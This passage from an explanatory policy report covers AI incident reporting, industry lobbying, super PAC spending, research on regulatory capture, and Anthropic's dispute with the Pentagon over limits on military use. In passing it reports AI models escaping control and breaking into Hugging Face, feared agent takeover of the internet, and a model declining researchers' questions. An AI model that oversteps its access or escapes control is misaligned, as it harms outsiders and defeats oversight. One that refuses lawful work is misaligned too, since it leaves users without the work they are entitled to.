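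The protection should therefore be narrow. It could stop a regulator from fining a company based on its prompt and complete report of an incident that stayed inside its systems. It should not cover harm to outsiders, false statements or facts that officials discover on their own. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have safely reported many of its 80 losses of control, but the break-in at Hugging Face would still have been open to investigation and lawsuits.

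Legislators would also have to decide who sees the reports, because other developers can't learn from confidential ones. At Hawley's hearing, METR's president, Chris Painter, urged companies and the government to publish more about such incidents. The regulator could compromise by publishing summaries, the number of reports each company had made, and how much of its own testing each company monitored. It could keep security flaws secret until they were fixed.

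Some incidents need more than a report from the company. After the break-in, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of AI misbehaviour, The Decoder reported. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board already investigates plane crashes this way, and litigants can't use its conclusions about a crash in a lawsuit for damages. A similar body for AI could have chosen which dates to examine at OpenAI and asked what the company knew in May.

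## How do lobbying and political conflict affect trust?

Policymakers have reason to doubt AI companies that lobby in private for something different from what they ask for in public. Political conflict also leads officials to interpret the same conduct in opposite ways. In 2026, some officials took the industry's calls for regulation as a warning, while others suspected a trick. When Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use, some saw the refusal as a sign of integrity, while others thought it made the company an unreliable supplier.

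Officials look at motives because they can't see most of what a company does. Suppose two developers tell a senator that a proposed safety test is unworkable. One has tried the test and found that it fails, while the other objects because the test would delay a product launch. A senator who can't run the test has to guess each developer's motive. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 article on regulating new technology, points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to experts, who in AI mostly work for dominant companies with a stake in the answer.

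### Public statements and private lobbying

In May 2023, Sam Altman told Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke those licences. A month later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published documents showing what OpenAI had asked for in Brussels.

The EU's AI Act puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems. In September 2022, while the EU was still drafting the act, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that its general-purpose models should not automatically count as high-risk. OpenAI opposed an amendment that would have covered models whose output people could mistake for human work. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in education and hiring, such as drafting exam questions for a person to review. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 largely gave OpenAI what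 it wanted on these points. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose models, so OpenAI's lobbying may not have changed the outcome.

These documents don't show that Altman misled Congress. OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before he testified, and before it released ChatGPT. Wanting licences for the most powerful systems is also consistent with opposing a high-risk label for every general-purpose model. OpenAI said that it had written the paper at policymakers' request and that it supported the EU's goals.

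Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now had a better objection to OpenAI's paper, which described the company's safeguards at length and presented them as a reason to regulate it less. He said that companies refuse when legislators propose making such safeguards the legal minimum. Officials can ask any company that boasts about its safety practices whether it would accept a law requiring them.

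Companies also disagreed with each other about California's bills. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After legislators made some of these changes, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill although it would have covered his company, xAI. Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed the narrower SB 53, while OpenAI lobbied against it.

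OpenAI's main argument against SB 1047 was that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead of the states. There are good reasons to prefer one national rule, but Congress had not passed one, so blocking the state bill in practice left no rule at all. An official could test whether a company sincerely prefers federal law by asking if it would support a state law that expires when Congress passes a federal one.

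### The rival political committees

By 2026 people in the AI industry were funding both sides of the argument over AI regulation through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants a single, light federal framework, while Public First supports stricter rules. The spending totals and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The figures for individual donors come from HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

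| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife ($25 million); investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($12.5 million each in 2025) | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time of the count | 10 of 17 |

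Leading the Future's success rate is less impressive than it looks, because many of its candidates were in safe seats.

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Manhattan Democratic primary. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against him and a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million for him, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Bores lost by 39% to 35%. His side spent more, so his defeat doesn't show that the industry can buy a seat, but a legislator considering a similar law would have noticed the $8.3 million spent against him.

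According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of big technology companies, said that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate legislators into avoiding AI safety altogether. If it intimidated some of them, their silence about AI companies would be a sign of fear rather than trust. It clearly didn't intimidate Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 and won a seat in the House with help from Public First.

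Brockman's donations make OpenAI's position harder to interpret. In June 2026 the company called for binding national rules and compulsory testing, while Brockman, its president, and his wife were the biggest named donors to a network that wanted light rules. Both positions favour federal law, so they don't flatly contradict each other, and the money was Brockman's own. Still, an official could reasonably give more weight to $25 million in donations than to a statement that cost nothing. Brockman backed out of donating a further $25 million in September, though it isn't clear why.

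Anthropic's political spending matches its public statements, which is a point in its favour. But a company could also spend heavily to support rules because it expected to profit from them.

Officials can't make these comparisons if they don't know where the money came from. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that found Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. HR NEWS adds that the groups calling for tougher rules also have a transparency problem.

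### Research on regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry's influence leads to policy that serves the industry at the public's expense. By this definition, a company that persuades officials to adopt a good rule has not captured them. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines how capture might happen in American AI policy.

The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts including a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups. They asked what captured policy would look like and showed the experts a list of ways companies can exert influence. Two of the researchers independently sorted the answers into categories.

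Experts most often pointed to agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider (15 interviews). For example, companies argued that regulation would help China win a race, or steered discussions into technical details where they knew more than anyone else. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in nine. Only four experts thought donations and gifts were important at the time.

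Some experts worried that voluntary commitments and safety frameworks also let AI companies set the agenda, because legislators would treat them as the starting point for regulation. California later did something close to this when it built SB 53 around companies' own frameworks. This isn't necessarily regulatory capture, since the law also made the frameworks enforceable.

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of the three said the idea that companies do this "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars, presumably because the cost already keeps most newcomers out.

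The study helps explain how influence works, but it is weak evidence of how much influence there is, because it reports the opinions of a small group and the researchers chose not to approach anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose models. The interviews took place before the super PACs existed, so donations would probably rank higher now.

A later study by researchers at Edinburgh and three other universities looked for signs of corporate influence in news articles about major AI events. It identified 27 patterns of influence and compared them with the methods of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Journalists tend to report on influence when it causes a scandal, so a study of news articles can't show how often companies' attempts at influence succeed.

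### When companies ask for regulation

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet.

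Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic committed to doing this unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

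Altman agreed and promised to give evaluators the same access. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed to the "right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for an industry standards body (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*).

Two days later President Trump asked when industry leaders had ever, "in the History of Business", called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Vice President JD Vance said the companies' pleas for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

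Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's former chief of staff, made nearly the same observation as Trump but drew the opposite conclusion. He said in The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* that he had never known an industry or a chief executive to ask for oversight, and that Washington was therefore "pushing an open door".

Companies have asked for regulation before. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco, and its rivals complained that the law would protect the company's market lead. Obama signed the law while Emanuel was working for him. A request for regulation can be sincere, profitable or both, and officials can't tell which from its rarity alone.

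Amodei's own essay gives grounds for suspicion, because it says that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down together, the leaders stay in front. Antitrust law is normally meant to stop competitors from agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Anthropic was also two months from its stock market listing, and a warning that AI is dangerously powerful also advertises that power to investors. TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* mentions critics who thought the rules would hold back smaller competitors.

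However, Anthropic made its first commitment without waiting for anyone else and gave METR access a month later. Amodei had been calling for regulation since at least 2023, and some of his own staff believed the danger was greater than the company admitted. He also angered an administration that Anthropic was already facing in court. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper, large technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors in recent decades. The paper opposes centralised AI regulation, so it is unlikely to be biased in favour of companies that ask for it.

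David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, told companies to "go ahead and pace the frontier" themselves and questioned whether their motives were "purely altruistic", according to The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’*. Slowing down alone is evidence that a company is sincere, because it gives up its lead. But a company that refuses may also be sincere, because its competitors would keep creating the same risk. This is the usual argument for having a law instead of relying on each company's conscience.

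A company's support for a rule that would hurt it more than its rivals would be better evidence of sincerity than a call for rules on the whole industry. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a company wants regulation mainly for safety. If 80% of sincere companies and 60% of self-serving ones would call for industry-wide rules, such a call raises the probability only to 57%. If 40% of sincere companies and 5% of self-serving ones would support a rule that hurt them more than their rivals, that support raises it from 50% to 89%.

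A rule that delayed only the most capable model on the market would currently be a good test for Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed different ways to measure a limit on capabilities, so officials could ask which company would reach each limit first. They could also look at whether a rule exempts small companies. SB 53 exempts smaller developers from its main duties, so supporting it was a poor way to keep out start-ups. Officials should also check whether a company still supports a rule once legislators have drafted the details, and what its lobbyists say in private.

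Officials don't always have to work out companies' motives. When Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for their federal testing programme, they treated the danger as real but wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. If the government does the testing itself, the companies' reasons for asking for it matter much less.

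### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Trump's distrust of Anthropic predated the essay. In the same series of posts, he accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and said his administration had stopped the company from doing bad things. By then the company and the administration had been fighting for months over what the military could do with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes most of the following dates from the appeals court's opinion:

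- **January 2026:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.
- **24 February:** Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept.
- **26 February:** Anthropic refused.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.
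- **August:** Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled against the government in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.
- **25 September:** The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in the other, by two votes to one.

Both rulings can stand because the Pentagon used two different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges in Washington accepted that one law requires the supplier to have a bad motive, and that Anthropic had none. But they read the other law, from 2018, as requiring only a reasonable concern about risk.

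The Pentagon worried that Claude might refuse to work when lives depended on it. The department had evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The court's majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

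This argument is serious because a commander has to know before a mission whether the software will work, and a wise restriction can cause a failure as easily as a foolish one. Anthropic's position also faces a democratic objection. Elected officials and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and voters can't remove a company that adds its own limits.

The argument better explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude than why it needed to label Anthropic a risk. That label also bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic had been open about its restrictions, and Judge Karen Henderson argued in her dissent that a supplier that enforces its limits honestly and openly is not the kind of risk the law covers. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, Judge Lin found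 that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no articulable basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model.

If other developers conclude that criticising the government is dangerous, officials will hear less from them. Even a company's warnings about AI can be used against it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November a Trump-aligned think tank supported the Pentagon in court by citing Anthropic's own statements about the threat from frontier models.

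Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December. For now the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude, but the ruling does not bar other parts of the government from using it.

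The two sides disagree partly because they want to rely on Anthropic for different things. The Pentagon wants a supplier that will do anything lawful it asks. A safety regulator wants a developer that keeps its limits when a powerful customer pushes against them, and Anthropic did so at the risk of losing a $200 million contract. But in the same month that Anthropic refused the Pentagon, it dropped its unconditional promise to pause training, partly because competitors might carry on. Its refusal is therefore good evidence of how it responds to political pressure, but much weaker evidence of how it responds to competition.
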